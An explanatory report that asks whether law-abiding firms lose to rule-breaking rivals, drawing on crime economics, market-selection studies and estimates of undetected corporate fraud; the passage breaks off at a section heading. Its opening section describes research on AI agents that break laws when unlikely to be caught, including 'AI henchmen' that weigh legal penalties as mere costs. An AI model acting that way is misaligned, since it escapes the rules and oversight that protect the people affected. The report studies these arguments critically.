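# Do rule-abiding firms lose to rule-breaking competitors in real markets?

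## The claim that rule-breakers win

Obeying the law costs companies money. A factory pays to clean its waste water, an employer pays overtime, and a drug maker waits years for permission to sell. A company that skips these steps can charge less than its rivals or reach the market sooner, so one might expect law-abiding companies in a competitive trade to eventually go under. Economists, accountants and criminologists have spent decades measuring parts of this question. Their findings now also matter to research on the risks of artificial intelligence, where some researchers use the same reasoning to predict which AI systems will dominate.

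In this report, a rule-breaking firm is one that violates a law or regulation that applies to it, whether or not anyone finds out. A compliant firm follows the rules its rival breaks. The selection argument is the claim that competition removes agents bound by rules and leaves the rest.

### The claim about AI and about companies

The best-known statement of this claim about AI comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) compare AI systems under the constraint "never break the law" with systems under the constraint "don't get caught breaking the law". They expect the second kind to outcompete the first because it has more options, since it may break the law when discovery is unlikely or the fines are small. An AI system that acts on its own toward a goal and breaks rules when it expects to gain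 by it is a loosely constrained AI agent. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same claim about businesses. Where stealing trade secrets or deceiving regulators is very lucrative and hard to detect, they write, a company willing to do it "can have an advantage".

That is a fairly modest statement, since it covers only certain situations. Hendrycks (2023) goes further in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, as part of a wider evolutionary argument about AI that other researchers dispute. He writes that agents with weaker constraints "will generally outperform" those with stronger ones, and his examples of weaker constraints include a willingness to risk getting caught when the fines do not exceed the profits. He reasons that weaker constraints give an agent more options. An agent able to break the law may seldom do so, but when an undetected violation would help, it does better than an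 agent that cannot. The quoted sentence comes from a story that Hendrycks himself calls speculative, though he later defends its logic at length.

Legal scholars have reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) describe "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their user and treat legal consequences as one more risk to weigh. A good henchman would obey most laws most of the time, much as a drug smuggler drives under the speed limit. O'Keefe and colleagues expect healthy demand for such agents because, from the user's side, every built-in duty to obey the law is "a tax on the principal's goals" (the principal is the person the agent works for). They predict that some people will choose henchmen if the law does nothing to stop them, which is a much weaker claim than that law-following agents will disappear.

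Politicians and executives say much the same about companies, usually as a complaint. President Barack Obama said in January 2013 that employers who follow the rules have to "compete against companies that are breaking the rules", and complained that October that firms hiring off the books at low wages and without overtime get "a competitive edge"; both statements are in the Public Papers of the Presidents (2013). In the UK government's *Fair Work Agency factsheet*, officials promise action against employers who flout the law, "to level the playing field for compliant businesses". President Donald Trump said in July 2025 that American AI companies could not succeed if they had to pay for every book and article they train on, and that "China's not doing it", as Publishers Weekly reported in *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025). He denied that such training breaks copyright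 law, but the competitive reasoning is the same, and he has also applied it to the US ban on foreign bribery.

The US vape market is the fullest recent example. Makers of vapes and similar nicotine products need a licence from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but many sellers of disposable vapes, often made in China, operate without one. BNN Bloomberg's *Battling unregulated vapes, Big Tobacco tries a new strategy* (2025) reports an estimate by British American Tobacco (BAT), which had applied for licences and waited, that disposables made up around 70 per cent of US vape sales in 2024. BAT's own US vape volumes had fallen by 33 million units, about 10 per cent, since 2022. The chief executive of its competitor Altria told investors that illicit products make up more than 70 per cent of the category, according to CSP Daily News' *Altria's Fourth-Quarter Revenues Dip*. Both companies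 have lobbied for a crackdown and have an incentive to blame unlicensed rivals for their own weak sales. Even so, it is hard to argue that rule-breaking is never profitable when most sales come from unlicensed products.

### Four premises

An advantage on some occasions does not remove anybody from a market. To get from the occasional advantage to a market full of rule-breakers, the selection argument needs four premises:

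1. Breaking the rule brings a gain that remains after expected penalties.
2. The firm turns that gain into growth or survival.
3. Competition removes less profitable firms, and does so quickly.
4. The rule-breaking trait persists in the firms that have it, and other firms copy it.

A violation pays on average when the firm's gain, G, is larger than p × L, where p is the probability of detection and L is the firm's loss if it is caught. That loss includes the legal penalty (fines, damages and settlements) and the reputational penalty, which is the value the firm loses because customers, lenders or staff afterwards deal with it on worse terms. *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance* (2005) sets out the US Environmental Protection Agency's approach, under which any civil penalty should at least recapture what the violator gained. Recapture alone would not deter a calculating firm,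 though. If a violation is worth $1 million, the penalty is $1 million and regulators catch one violator in five, the expected penalty is $200,000 and the firm comes out $800,000 ahead on average.

The size of G also depends on how other people respond. Extra options cannot hurt an agent that acts alone, but they can hurt one whose partners can see them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who meet in pairs for a one-off deal in which each side gains by cheating the other. Each person first picks either an AI that can only cooperate or one that is free to cheat, and the other side sees the choice. Some people are willing to cooperate if they expect cooperation back, but when there are too few of them, nobody trusts anybody and everyone cheats. The visible constraint solves that problem because the partner knows the AI will cooperate, so the constrained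 AI can be worth more to its user than the unconstrained one.

The constrained side still loses in the model. Selfish users exploit those who chose a constrained AI, earn more, and become more common until demand for the constrained AI falls to zero. Ao and Wu also find that if people can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unconstrained, one possible outcome is that everybody adopts the constraint and selfishness brings no advantage, though there are other, worse outcomes. Similarly, customers and lenders can refuse to deal with a firm known to cheat, and researchers can measure how often they do.

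A firm that gains by breaking a rule does not necessarily grow. Its managers can keep the money or spend it on hiding the violation, and a firm that pays bribes gives part of the gain to officials. If several firms in a trade break the same rule, competition among them passes the savings on to customers as lower prices. The rule-breakers then have no advantage over one another, but a compliant firm is still at a disadvantage.

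How quickly a rule-breaker drives out its rivals matters because its risk of being caught builds up over time. A firm with a 5 per cent chance of discovery each year has about a 40 per cent chance of discovery within ten years. A compliant rival that can survive for a decade will therefore often see the rule-breaker caught, but one that runs out of money in a year usually will not. Thin margins reduce the time a compliant firm can hold out. An Australian inquiry heard in 2026 that security contracts often run on margins of three to five per cent, and that operators who underpaid guards undercut compliant firms in a "race to the bottom", Shepparton News reported. At such margins, a competitor that cuts its total costs by 5 per cent through underpayment can quote a price at which the compliant firm earns nothing.

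Hendrycks takes the premise about persistence and copying from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who held that selection operates when individuals differ, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Among companies the resemblance is loose, since a new chief executive or a cautious legal department can change a firm's conduct in weeks. For example, in August 2025 BAT's US unit, Reynolds American, was preparing to sell a disposable vape without a licence, according to BNN Bloomberg. The FDA considered this unlawful, but Reynolds argued that the agency was using its discretion not to act against products with a pending application. By late October, with the FDA moving against unlicensed products, BAT had paused the launch, as Business Day reported in *BAT delays US vape launch amid FDA focus on unlicensed products* (2025).

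The rule itself then began to weaken. In May 2026 the FDA published guidance on its enforcement priorities for vapes and nicotine pouches that lack authorisation. In a letter to Reynolds released by Senator Durbin's office (2026), six US senators wrote that the guidance lets companies sell flavoured vapes without the approval the law requires, and noted that Reynolds had given $5 million to President Trump's political operation days before. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, sued. Its complaint, *Campaign For Tobacco Free Kids v. FDA Complaint* (2026), describes the guidance as an attempt to let large numbers of products skip a review that Congress made compulsory. So a large company did move to copy its rule-breaking rivals, as the selection argument predicts, but it dropped the plan within about ten weeks when enforcement looked more likely. Bankruptcies would have changed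 the mix of firms far more slowly.

### What "lose" means, and which rules

People who say that honest firms lose may mean that they earn lower profits, hold a smaller share of the market, or exit through closure or bankruptcy. (Mergers don't count as exit here, since a buyer may pay a high price for a healthy firm.) A firm can suffer one of these losses without the others. BAT lost vape sales and its profits suffered, yet it remains one of the largest tobacco companies in the world. Obama's complaint is true if honest firms merely earn lower profits. The selection argument requires them to exit, or at least to shrink until their market share is negligible, and a study that finds rule-breakers earn more does not show that.

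The type of rule matters as much, because it determines whether the victims can punish the firm themselves. Some rules, such as food safety standards, wage laws and requirements for honest accounts, protect the firm's customers, staff, lenders and investors. Breaking them causes second-party harm, and the reputational penalty may be large because victims who find out can take their business elsewhere. Other rules protect people who never trade with the firm, such as the neighbours of a polluting plant, and breaking them causes third-party harm. These victims have no business to withdraw, so unless the firm's buyers care on their behalf, nearly all the deterrence has to come from the law.

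Some rules protect competition, such as the bans on cartels, on bribing officials for contracts and on stealing trade secrets, but breaking them affects compliant rivals in different ways. A firm that bribes or steals takes business directly from a compliant rival, but a cartel raises prices, so a compliant firm outside it can charge more too and may gain. Many rules also protect more than one group. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the vape law requires a maker to show that its product is appropriate for public health, counting both people who use tobacco and people who do not. Customers are unlikely to punish a breach of that rule, since many of them want the unlicensed flavours.

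### Why scandals cannot settle the question

Arguments about honesty in business usually rely on famous cases, and the same case can support both sides. Siemens, the German engineering group, paid bribes around the world for years. In PBS's *At Siemens, Bribery Was Just a Line Item* (2009), a former manager named Siekaczek, who said he ran a bribery budget of $40 million to $50 million a year from 2002 to 2006, described the payments as "about keeping the business unit alive". Peter Solmssen, the company's general counsel during the clean-up, maintains in *Siemens and the battle against bribery and corruption* that the anti-corruption effort cost very little and that profits only grew. Neither is a neutral witness, since Siekaczek was explaining his own crimes and Solmssen was defending his employer's reform. They could also both be right, because Siekaczek was talking about a telecommunications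 subsidiary and Solmssen about the whole group. We can't know how Siemens would have done in those years without the bribes.

Collecting more scandals would not help, because a scandal happens only when somebody finds out. If the selection argument is true, its best examples are firms that nobody caught, and the compliant firms that lost contracts to them did not make the news either. A company in trouble also has more reason to fake its accounts, so when it collapses after exposure, the fraud may have been a symptom of its decline rather than its cause.

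Scandals also include firms that broke the rules by accident. Bryan de Caires, the head of the Australian security industry's association, told the inquiry that most underpayment in the industry is accidental and comes from ambiguous pay rules and payroll systems, according to Shepparton News. He was speaking for the employers, but if he is even partly right, the average rule-breaking firm is a poor proxy for the henchman described by O'Keefe and colleagues, which breaks a law only when the odds favour it. Averages over all violators will tend to understate what a careful one can gain.

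Other kinds of evidence avoid parts of this problem. Formal models show which conditions the four premises need, though not how often real markets meet them. Estimates of undetected misconduct supply the probability of detection. Event studies estimate the financial loss from exposure by comparing a share's return around a piece of news with the return expected without it, and follow-ups of exposed firms show whether they shrink or close. Natural experiments, in which a law binds some firms but not their rivals, come closest to the missing comparison, along with experiments that assign inspections at random. Comparisons of growth test whether the gain from breaking rules makes firms larger, though fast-growing firms may also have more chances to break rules. Case histories can show how a violation made or lost money, but they are poor evidence of what is typical.

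Unlike the Siemens case, simulated markets run by AI agents can be rerun. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) started with 20 agents whose instructions were mutated copies of a single prompt, and market success decided which agents continued into the next generation. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for points, and those that made the fewest harmful choices finished at the top. That ranking depends on how heavily the simulation penalised harm, and real regulators and customers may not penalise it at the same rate.

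## When breaking rules pays, and how fast markets remove weaker firms

The condition under which a violation pays, G greater than p × L, comes from an economic theory of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of his 1968 article, assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. On this view criminals want much the same things as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker wrote the value of an offence to the offender as

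p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the probability of conviction, and U is the value the offender puts on a sum of money. Someone who values every dollar equally cares only about the average result, Y − p × f, so the offence pays when Y is larger than p × f.

Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery. It arguably fits companies better than individual criminals, because a shareholder with small stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to fear one large fine and can focus on average results. Many firms suffer from exposure without being convicted, so for companies the probability of detection has to replace Becker's probability of conviction. L is then the average loss among exposed firms, including those that settle for small sums.

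Suppose a firm saves 2 per cent of its revenue a year by skipping required safety checks. Over five years, it gains 10 per cent of one year's revenue. If the chance of exposure is one third, close to a well-known estimate for fraud at large listed companies, the firm breaks even when exposure costs it 30 per cent of a year's revenue, because a third of 30 is 10. At a 5 per cent profit margin, that is six years of profit. Delay helps the rule-breaker, since the savings arrive every year and the penalty comes late. If the firm discounts future money at 10 per cent a year and is exposed at the end of the fifth year, the break-even loss rises to about 37 per cent.

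In Becker's theory, a government can make up for a low chance of conviction with a harsher punishment. If offenders care only about the average outcome, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment deters them just as well and saves money on police. With companies this eventually stops working, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. At a 2 per cent chance of exposure, the firm in the example would have to face a loss of five years' revenue to be deterred, which is more than most firms are worth. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) lists limited liability and bankruptcy among the reasons that penalties on companies stay too low. Purdue Pharma, which fraudulently marketed opioid painkillers, faced claims in the trillions of dollars when it filed for bankruptcy in 2019. In an essay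 on the same research, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer contrast those claims with a settlement of $7.4 billion and note that the owners had already taken out billions in dividends. Claims are not proven damages, but nobody expected the company to be able to pay more than a small fraction of them.

### Customers can punish a firm and outsiders usually can't

Part of L comes from customers who leave. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked whether the threat of losing customers could alone keep sellers honest if no court enforced contracts. In their model, managers don't value honesty for its own sake, and buyers can't judge quality before they buy. Conditions are otherwise nearly ideal for the threat to work, because as soon as a firm cheats one customer, all customers know, and none ever buys high-quality goods from it again.

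A firm in a perfectly competitive market cheats even if it will lose future business, because competition has pushed the price down to cost and that business would earn it nothing. A firm keeps its promises only if the price stays far enough above cost that the future profits it would lose exceed the one-time gain from cheating. Buyers must also know which firm cheated. Otherwise the damage falls on every seller in the trade, and the cheat bears only a small part of it.

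Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the margin has to be. Let c be the cost of making the good product, c₀ the cost of making the worst version the firm can legally sell, and r the interest rate over the time between purchases. A firm that cheats once and leaves the market earns the price minus c₀. An honest firm earns the price minus c in every period, and that stream is worth (1 + r)/r times as much today. The two strategies are equally good when

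price = c + r × (c − c₀)

If the good version costs $100 to make, the shoddy one costs $60, customers buy every year and the interest rate is 5 per cent, a price of $102 is enough to keep the firm honest. The required price rises quickly when buyers return less often or notice less. For a washing machine that people replace every ten years, the interest rate over the period is about 63 per cent, and the price has to be about $125. Shapiro also considers features that buyers struggle to check even after purchase, such as safety. If buyers return every year but notice the true quality only one time in ten, the price has to be $120.

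Both models concern second-party harm. If the washing machine maker saves its $40 a unit by dumping solvent in a river, its customers still get the machine they paid for, so the extra margin does not deter the dumping. In the earlier example, exposure had to cost the firm 30 per cent of a year's revenue. A firm that cheated its customers might lose 20 per cent in sales, leaving 10 per cent to come from a legal penalty, whereas the penalty for poisoning a river would have to supply nearly all of the 30 per cent.

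The line between second-party and third-party harm is blurry. A bank may reasonably wonder what else a firm that dumps solvent is hiding, but some customers have nowhere else to go. The Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over wildfires caused by its neglected power lines, and paid $3.4 million in fines, or about $40,000 a death, according to Admati and colleagues. Households can't easily switch to another company's power lines. The fires cost PG&E far more than the fines, because claims from victims had driven it into bankruptcy in 2019, but those claims were a legal penalty too.

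### Why honest firms may follow

The dispute over whether markets corrupt people is old. Dewatripont and Tirole recall that Hume and Montesquieu credited markets with creating trust among strangers. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, was pessimistic, at least about the short run. He imagines an owner who wants to behave well and will give up some income to do so. When a rival cuts its costs by, say, hiring children, it also cuts its prices. The honest owner must match those prices, so he earns less and can afford less good behaviour. If the market is competitive enough, he hires children as well or goes out of business. This can happen without the owner becoming any greedier.

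Shleifer's argument applies only to misconduct that helps a firm compete, and his treatment of bribery shows the difference. An importer who pays a customs officer $3 to overlook a $10 duty can undercut every importer who pays the duty, and competition pushes the others to do the same. Since the importer and the officer both gain, neither reports the other, so the chance of detection is low as well. If an official instead demands a bribe for a permit that the firm is entitled to anyway, the bribe raises the firm's costs and gives it a reason to complain. (Shleifer adds that this second kind can still spread where officials have to buy their jobs, because only those who collect bribes can afford the posts.)

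Shleifer doubts that customers will fix the problem by rewarding good firms, since most people want cheaper shoes and don't ask who made them. Firms with a valuable brand, like Nike, have profits to spare and can give in to protests, but their anonymous suppliers have no such profits. Klein and Leffler also found that a firm needs profits above the competitive level to stay honest, but in their account the firm behaves well to avoid losing those profits, while in Shleifer's it uses them to cover the cost of behaving well. Shleifer is more optimistic about the long run, because competition makes countries richer and richer countries pay more for ethical conduct and law enforcement. His paper is a short argument from five examples, some of them legal, like high executive pay, and he doesn't measure how far any of the practices spread.

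In Shleifer's account, competition wears down an owner's scruples. Admati and colleagues describe how shareholders can produce the same result from inside a company. In their model, a manager divides his effort between a harmless activity and a harmful but profitable one. Shareholders can't legally pay him to break the law, but they can give him a share of the profits, which is enough incentive if misconduct is profitable. In their numerical example, the manager puts 36 per cent of his effort into misconduct, which raises profits from 4 to 5 and does 9 units of harm to society.

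Then the government introduces a small fine that rises with the misconduct. If the manager's pay stays the same, harm falls to 7.65. But the fine also makes his shares worth less, so he works less hard. The shareholders raise his stake from 0.40 to 0.42 per cent of profits to restore his full effort, and harm climbs to 8.17. This routine pay adjustment undoes nearly two fifths of the fine's effect. Fining the manager personally has a stronger effect, but companies commonly insure their executives or promise to cover such costs, which turns the manager's fine back into a modest fine on the company. The researchers add that more pay could also overcome a manager's moral qualms, and that a company interested only in profit would avoid hiring anyone who had them. If they are right, rule-breaking can spread through hiring and pay decisions without any honest firm going bankrupt.

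In the same model, leniency for companies that confess can encourage misconduct. The US Department of Justice promised in May 2025 not to prosecute companies that report themselves, cooperate and put things right. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2026) argues that a company governed for its shareholders will accept only if confessing is more profitable than hiding. But a discount large enough to make confession attractive also raises the expected profit from the misconduct, so the company may do more of it before confessing. Leniency may still shorten each episode, so total harm could rise or fall. The article favors mandatory monitoring and rewards for whistleblowers, which raise p without lowering L.

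Their conclusions depend heavily on their explicit assumption that enforcement is too weak to make misconduct unprofitable. In the same model, a large enough fine on the company stops the misconduct, however the shareholders set the manager's pay.

### How fast a market changes hands

Even if breaking a rule pays, the selection argument also requires markets to remove the firms that follow it. Economists often trace the idea that markets remove weaker firms to Alchian (1950), *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He argued that firms can't know in advance which decision will earn the most, but those that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were thinking. He compares them to thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road has the stations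 can predict which travellers will still be moving the next day.

In Alchian's account, a firm survives if it makes positive profits, so it only has to be good enough relative to its actual rivals. A compliant firm can therefore earn less than a rule-breaker for decades and stay in business if it covers its costs. Whether it can depends on the price, which depends on how much of the market rule-breakers can supply. While they can supply only a small share, some customers still have to buy from compliant firms at prices that cover those firms' costs.

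Luck also affects which firms survive. Alchian borrows a thought experiment from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops as soon as its two players are level again. After ten years of tossing all day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. An old company, including one that breaks rules, may likewise owe its age to chance. If a thousand firms each run a 5 per cent risk of exposure every year, about 360 will escape it for twenty years by luck alone, and they will look skilful.

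Economists and biologists describe the speed of selection with the replicator equation. If sᵢ is the market share of one type of firm, gᵢ its growth rate and ḡ the average growth rate of the whole market, weighted by share, then

change in sᵢ per year = sᵢ × (gᵢ − ḡ)

A type of firm gains market share when it grows faster than the market average, and it gains slowly at first because its share is small. If a market has only rule-breakers and compliant firms, the ratio of the rule-breakers' share to the compliant firms' share grows at a steady rate equal to the difference between their growth rates. If rule-breakers start with 10 per cent of the market, that ratio is 1 to 9, and it has to grow ninefold before they hold half.

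| Growth advantage of rule-breakers | Years to go from 10% to 50% of the market | Years to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 110 | 220 |
| 5 points a year | 44 | 88 |
| 10 points a year | 22 | 44 |
| 20 points a year | 11 | 22 |

The firm in the earlier example could hope to grow about 2 points faster than its rivals if it needs a dollar of assets for every dollar of sales and reinvests its whole saving of 2 per cent of revenue. At that rate, the takeover would take longer than most laws and nearly all companies last. With a 20-point advantage it would take eleven years, and few compliant firms can survive losing ground for that long.

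The calculation so far leaves out the risk of exposure. Suppose each rule-breaker has a 5 per cent chance a year of a scandal that halves its size. This reduces average growth by 2.5 points a year, turning a 2-point advantage into a 0.5-point disadvantage. The typical rule-breaker does worse, with a disadvantage of about 1.5 points, because a firm that halves has to double to recover. After twenty years, about 36 per cent of rule-breakers have escaped exposure and are nearly 50 per cent larger than compliant firms that started at the same size. Rule-breakers that have had one scandal are about 25 per cent smaller than those compliant firms, and the average across all rule-breakers is about 10 per cent smaller.

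In a market with many small firms, the rule-breakers' combined share follows the average outcome, because the lucky ones make up for many of the others. In a market with three or four firms, the typical outcome is a better guide. The same scandals barely slow a firm with a 20-point advantage, which still gains 17.5 points a year on average and would take half the market in under thirteen years. A firm with small illegal savings therefore needs a very low risk of exposure to win a market, while a firm whose violation lets it grow several times faster than its rivals can survive considerable bad luck.

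The equation leaves out copying because it assumes firms never change type. But Shleifer's honest owner starts breaking the rules after a bad year, and BAT came close to copying its unlicensed rivals. Copying can make rule-breaking common in a few years, even when growth differences are so small that selection would take a century.

### How strongly real markets select

Economists have studied how markets remove weaker firms mostly by measuring productivity, the amount a firm produces from its inputs. Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which they would not if markets removed weak firms quickly. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reported that in a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant near the top makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant near the bottom. These gaps last for years. A rule that costs 2 per cent of revenue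 is a small handicap by comparison, and many firms with much larger disadvantages stay in business.

Part of the gap is an artefact of measurement. Most studies lack data on a plant's physical output, so they use its sales, which depend on prices as well as efficiency. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Efficient producers tended to charge lower prices, so sales figures understated their productivity. Once the researchers separated efficiency from demand, each had a stronger effect on survival than earlier studies had suggested. Markets appear to select for profitability whatever its source, which puts compliant firms at a disadvantage because competitors can lower their costs by withholding wages as well as by using better machines.

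By contrast, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the `fitter'?*, followed a representative group of new US firms and found that growth went mainly with labour productivity, while profitability played a negligible role. More productive firms were also more likely to survive, but more profitable ones were not, and all these differences together explained only a modest part of which firms closed. This result and that of Foster and colleagues may both hold, since this study covers a broad set of young firms and theirs looked at selected industries in more detail. If profitability matters this little, a violation that only raises a firm's profit margin won't help it take over a market, but one that raises output per recorded worker, such as unpaid overtime, might.

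Evidence from older firms in Europe also suggests weak selection. Secchi (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, studied large samples of Italian and French industrial firms. The more efficient firms earned persistently higher profits but grew hardly any faster, and Secchi concluded that selection is "much less strong than usually assumed". Dosi, Moschella and Tamagni, in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth across US and Europe*, found a similarly weak link between productivity and growth among manufacturers in France, Germany, the UK and the US, although it was stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

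These studies measure ordinary differences in efficiency, and none of them identifies rule-breakers. A firm that saves money illegally might use it differently from a more efficient firm, for instance by cutting prices as fast as possible before anyone finds out. Still, the evidence counts against the second and third premises of the selection argument, that firms turn gains into growth and that competition quickly removes less profitable firms. In most of these samples, a firm could be well ahead of its rivals for years without growing much faster or driving them out. The evidence fits much better with the weaker claim that honest firms earn less.

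Selection also seems to have weakened in the United States. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues found in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020) that productivity differences between US businesses had grown over recent decades, while employment responded less to them. Productive firms now hire less than equally productive firms did in the 1980s, and unproductive firms cut fewer jobs.

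Competition can make selection harsher. *Trade Reforms and Market Selection*, by Eslava, Haltiwanger and colleagues, examines a Colombian reform that cut tariffs more in some manufacturing sectors than in others. Productivity, demand and input costs all affected which plants closed, and their effects were larger where foreign competition had increased more. A plant that could survive while obeying an expensive rule under a high tariff might therefore close once the tariff was gone, even if none of its competitors had changed their behaviour.

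## How much corporate rule-breaking goes undetected

Whether a violation is profitable depends heavily on the probability of detection, which is hard to measure because researchers mostly see the violations that somebody found. About 4 per cent of companies on the two main US stock exchanges restate their earnings each year, meaning that they publicly correct figures they had already reported. Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?* (GAAP is the set of accounting rules that US companies follow), points out that this rate could arise if every company misstated its earnings and only 4 per cent had to correct them, or if only 4 per cent misstated them and all of those had to. The share of companies that misstate their earnings could also be anywhere in between.

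Hidden violations also distort comparisons between firms. When researchers compare known offenders with all other firms, the supposedly compliant group includes offenders that regulators missed.

Even the records of known offenders are incomplete. *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* (2017) checked four databases against 1,243 cases in which US authorities had penalised firms for misrepresenting their finances. Most of the events in the databases were unrelated to fraud, and three of the four omitted many events they should have included. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed US companies, also leaves some misreporting unpunished. According to *The road not taken*, researchers have found geographic and political biases in the SEC's choice of cases.

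### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

The best-known way round the problem uses the collapse of Enron, an American energy company, in an accounting scandal in late 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, collapsed as a result. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine their books closely. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched these companies for similar fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this increased scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected.

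They start from a basic rule of probability:

share of firms exposed = share of firms committing fraud × probability that a fraud is exposed

Normally only the rate of exposed fraud is known, not the true rate. Dyck and colleagues assume that Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other firms before Andersen collapsed, and that all of those clients' frauds came to light afterwards. If these assumptions hold, the exposure rate among former Andersen clients equals the true rate of fraud, and dividing other firms' exposure rate by it gives the normal probability of detection. For example, if 6 per cent of former clients were found to have committed fraud but only 2 per cent of other firms were, then one in three frauds at other firms would be detected.

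The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only frauds that began by the end of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003. Hardly anyone foresaw Andersen's collapse, so its clients couldn't have cleaned up their accounts in advance.

The estimated probability of detection was 0.29 for securities fraud exposed by auditors, 0.34 for restatements that went beyond clerical errors, 0.47 for all securities fraud that led to shareholder lawsuits, and 0.52 for cases that led to SEC enforcement. The two higher figures probably overstate detection. Shareholders can sue a company for hiding a price-fixing scheme, for example, but a new auditor is unlikely to uncover one. The SEC has a limited budget and doesn't pursue every case. Dyck and colleagues therefore based their best estimate of 0.33 (95 per cent confidence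 interval 0.24 to 0.45) on auditor-exposed fraud and restatements.

In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that are detected, gives an estimate that 10 per cent of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with an interval from 7 to 14 per cent. These are alleged frauds, since companies settle securities fraud lawsuits before a court can rule on intent. Dividing the restatement rate by the same figure gives an estimate that 41 per cent of companies misreport in a year, though the researchers don't consider all of that misreporting severe.

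Andersen's auditing appears to have been normal, despite its conviction for obstructing justice (which a higher court later overturned). On eight measures of actual or likely fraud, its clients looked no worse than other companies between 1998 and 2000. After 2003, when the extra attention had faded, fraud was exposed at similar rates among former clients and other firms. If Andersen had simply attracted dishonest companies, its former clients should have continued to be exposed more often.

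Some frauds among former clients must have stayed hidden, contrary to the estimate's assumption, and other firms also faced more scrutiny after Enron. Both facts make normal detection look more likely than it is, so Dyck and colleagues treat 0.33 as an upper bound. But the estimate could also be too low. Nervous new auditors may have demanded corrections that an ordinary auditor would never have requested, which would make former clients look unusually bad and normal detection look unusually weak. Restatements are the most exposed to this problem, and they supply most of the cases behind the 0.33.

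Fraud at smaller listed companies seems more likely to go undetected. Repeating the analysis for these companies lowered the estimated detection rate based on lawsuits from 0.47 to 0.29, probably because lawyers have less to gain from suing a company with little money.

### Why other estimates are much lower

Other researchers put detection far below one third. Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2023), in *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, trained statistical models on past enforcement cases to recognise companies that misrepresent their finances. Their basic model implies that 22.3 per cent of listed firms misrepresent their finances in ways regulators could punish in an average year. Since the average violation lasts 3.1 years, about 7.2 per cent of firms start one each year. Regulators eventually sanction only 3.5 per cent of those firms.

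Zakolyukina instead modelled the incentives of a chief executive whose wealth depends on the share price, and who can inflate earnings but risks a penalty if the company later has to restate them. She estimated the probability of detection and the size of penalty that best fitted data on restatements, share prices and pay from 2003 to 2010. The estimated chance of detection was 2.95 per cent a year, or about 14 per cent over five years. Under these estimates, 60 per cent of chief executives misstate earnings at least once.

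*Consequences of Misreporting* (Celentano, Choi and Coyle, 2026) uses a newer model of this kind, in which firms inflate their profits to raise money more cheaply. The paper estimates a 2.1 per cent chance of detection a year, or about 10 per cent over five years. At that rate, a firm that misreported continuously would be found out once in 48 years on average.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Dyck and colleagues count a fraud as detected however it comes to light, while Alawadhi and colleagues count only the cases that regulators punish. Suppose a company restates its accounts, fires its chief executive and settles with its shareholders, but never hears from the SEC. Its fraud is part of the 33 per cent detected in the first study and part of the 96.5 per cent unpunished in the second. Alawadhi and colleagues also include small companies and define misconduct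 more broadly, covering more than twice the 10 per cent of firms that Dyck and colleagues estimate commit securities fraud. Zakolyukina's 2.95 per cent is a yearly figure, so it has to be added up over the life of a misstatement before it can be compared with the 33 per cent.

The model used by Alawadhi and colleagues is trained to identify offenders from the ones that regulators caught. Given one sanctioned firm and one unsanctioned firm, it assigns the sanctioned firm the higher risk about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If it mistakes many honest firms for offenders, misrepresentation is less common than the estimated 22.3 per cent, and the chance of punishment is higher than the estimated 3.5 per cent.

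The incentive models assume that managers misreport when they expect to gain by it, so they can't serve as independent evidence that misreporting pays. The results also depend on the details of the model. *Is Earnings Management Really Rampant?* fits a different model to company earnings and share prices and concludes that manipulation is modest.

Dyck and colleagues' estimate implies that about 7 per cent of large companies with a clean record in a given year are hiding a securities fraud, while Alawadhi and colleagues' puts the share of apparently clean firms hiding some kind of misrepresentation at more than a fifth. Studies that compare rule-breakers with apparently clean firms will therefore tend to understate the true difference between rule-breakers and compliant firms.

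### Counting cartels like wildlife

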